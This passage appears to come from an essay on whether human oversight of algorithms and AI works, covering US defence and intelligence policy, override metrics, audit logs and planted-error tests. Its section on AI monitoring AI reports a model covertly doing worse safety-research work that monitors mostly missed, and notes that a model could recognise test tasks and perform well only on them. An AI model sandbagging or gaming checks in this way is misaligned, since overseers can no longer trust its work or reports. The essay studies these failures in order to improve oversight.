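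NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by September 3, 2026) and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, since Oliverio still cited the 2023 version as the Pentagon's rule on September 16. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A law would make the phrase harder for the Pentagon to drop but would not make its meaning clearer.

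### Can a rule ask for something people cannot do?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. Research on how people use algorithms suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when the algorithm is wrong. Green argued that the policies nevertheless reassure everyone, which helps governments justify using flawed systems without fixing them.

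Suppose a benefits office wants to buy a system that wrongly accuses one honest family in ten of fraud. An oversight rule lets the minister promise that an official will review every case, instead of having to defend that error rate. The office buys the system, but if hurried officials correct only one mistake in five, it still wrongly accuses 8 percent of honest families. When a family complains, the company can say that the official made the decision, and the official can say that the system recommended it.

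Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the form of human oversight it proposes. The public could then review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

People can sometimes oversee AI effectively. West Point cadets accepted fewer wrong answers than comparable members of the public, and physicians did better with a warning specific to each case. These results count against a general claim that people cannot oversee machines, but much less against Green's proposal, under which this kind of evidence would be required. The main remaining dispute is over who should have to produce it, and there is a strong case that the agency should, because it has the records and chose the system.

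Oversight has purposes besides catching errors. An official can listen to a family whose circumstances do not fit the form, and a court can ask that official for reasons. These benefits remain even if the official misses most of the system's mistakes, but they require an official with the power to change the result, and they do not excuse a bad system.

Having no oversight rule might also be worse, because an agency determined to use a flawed system could then use it without any review. A weak check is better than none if the agency would have bought the system anyway, but it does harm if the promise of review is what got the system approved. Which case is more common is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by agency. When leaders have already decided on rapid adoption, as in NSPM-11, dropping the check seems unlikely to slow them down.

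Green's second stage would be difficult for an intelligence agency, which cannot hold a public hearing on a secret system. Congressional committees or inspectors general with access to classified information could review the system instead. That would be less democratic, but they could still demand evidence that the oversight works.

### Why counting overrides is not enough

An agency under pressure to prove that its officials use their judgment may count how often they reject the machine's advice. That count alone is little evidence of judgment. Suppose the three readers from the earlier formula, who all use a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, are officials in the benefits office.

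| Official | Share of all recommendations rejected | Share of wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 7.5% | 30% |
| Suspicious | 54% | 90% |
| Discerning | 12.5% | 80% |
| Rejects every eighth case unread | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The last two officials would look identical in an annual report. If managers set a target of 12.5 percent, the easiest way for officials to meet it would be to reject cases at random.

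Incentives can push the number of overrides in either direction. An official who wrongly overrides the system takes the blame personally, whereas one who wrongly follows it can blame the system. This gives cautious people a reason to follow advice they doubt. A manager who publicly praises overrides could have the opposite effect and lead staff to reject more good advice. To learn anything useful from the count, the office has to check afterward which rejections and acceptances were right, at least in a random sample of cases.

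### When AI monitors AI

AI developers face a similar problem with their own systems. They use AI models to run experiments on other models and to search records of those models' actions for misconduct. There is far too much for people to read, so the human overseers depend on AI for much of what they know. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this.

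Poor work is hard to catch when it gives the reviewer no obvious reason to reject it. Suppose a model tests a new way of detecting deception and reports that the method failed. The researchers cannot tell from the report whether the method is bad or the model did not try hard enough. They need other evidence, such as results from a person or an unrelated model that repeats part of the experiment.

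They could also mix in tasks they have already solved, so they know what good work would achieve. If a model has an independent one-in-ten chance of doing poor work on each task, the chance that it does well on all of 50 such tasks is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5 percent. The test fails if the model can recognize these tasks and saves its best work for them, so they have to look like ordinary research.

A researcher who finds a problem a week before a product launch needs the authority to delay the launch, or at least direct access to someone who has it. Better monitoring will not help if the company releases the model regardless of the findings.

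### What an institution can change

Several measures apply to the whole institution rather than to the individual reader. They serve different needs, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Measure | What it would provide | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI's contributions | Information about where a claim came from | Already required in US intelligence, but not shown to help readers catch errors |
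| Audit logs | A record of which needs went unmet | US rules require AI that agencies can audit; the effect on judgment is untested |
| Limits on output | Time | A proposal, with indirect support from experiments on time pressure |
| Reserved time for estimates | Time and practice | Agencies have tried separate units, which tended to lose staff to daily work |
| Scored forecasts | Competence | Researchers have done it with real intelligence forecasts; the effect on later ones is unmeasured |
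| Planted errors | A measure of how well reviewers check | Experimenters use them routinely; apparently untested as a regular practice in intelligence |

**Labels.** ODNI has already standardized how analysts cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI, as Federal News Network reported. A label can change how readers behave, as Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggests. But a reader who trusts every AI-labeled report a little less will discount good advice along with bad, and once AI has influenced nearly every report, a general label no longer distinguishes them. Marking which judgments in the Tavora draft came from the AI, and which cables it had read, would have been more useful. The deputy ambassador might then have noticed that nobody had consulted the naval base.

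US law requires the intelligence agencies' AI policies to cover audit documentation and testing, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*. Such audits can show whether an AI system performs as expected, but an agency also needs to know how its people use the system. A fuller audit log would record when the reviewer opened the draft, which sources they read and what they changed. It would have shown that Tavora's editor spent four minutes on the item. Managers would have to be careful with this information, because reviewers who are judged by how long a cable stays open will leave cables open when they aren't reading them.

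Reserved hours and limits on output both protect time, but neither makes people use it well. They work best together, because reserved hours are the first thing people give up when the number of reports has no limit. A limit also needs an exception for emergencies, with an end date. American agencies learned in the 1990s that priorities set during one crisis can last into the next.

None of the measures in the table gives anyone authority to refuse. An institution could start by making approval and refusal equally easy. The deputy ambassador should have been able to send the draft back with one sentence about the fuel. Or the system could have required a sentence of explanation for either choice, which would at least have made approval less automatic. Nobody seems to have tested either idea in an intelligence agency, and neither would help much where analysts think they could lose their jobs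 for disagreeing.

Scoring forecasts would let an agency find out whether it meets the accuracy standard in Directive 203. It could also reveal a consistent bias, such as the Canadian analysts' underconfidence, that nobody could discover from a single forecast. Even scores that arrive after the agency has replaced its AI model can show which analysts and methods deserve more trust.

An agency could plant known errors in a few AI drafts to see whether reviewers find them, then remove any that remain before publication. Airports test baggage inspectors in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto their screens. If reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, the detection rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 45 to 75. That estimate is too imprecise to rank individuals but good enough to show that an office has a problem.

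The agency can also use this rate to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. If the same reviewers found 90 real errors during the period, and these were as easy to find as the planted ones, the drafts contained about 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150, and reviewers missed about 60. If real errors are harder to find and reviewers catch only 30 percent of them, the drafts contained about 300, and reviewers missed about 210. The agency should therefore plant the kinds of mistakes its reviewers have missed before. It would learn more from a draft that presents one source as three, or leaves out the only cable that contradicts it, than from one with a misspelled name, which is easy to insert but also easy to catch.
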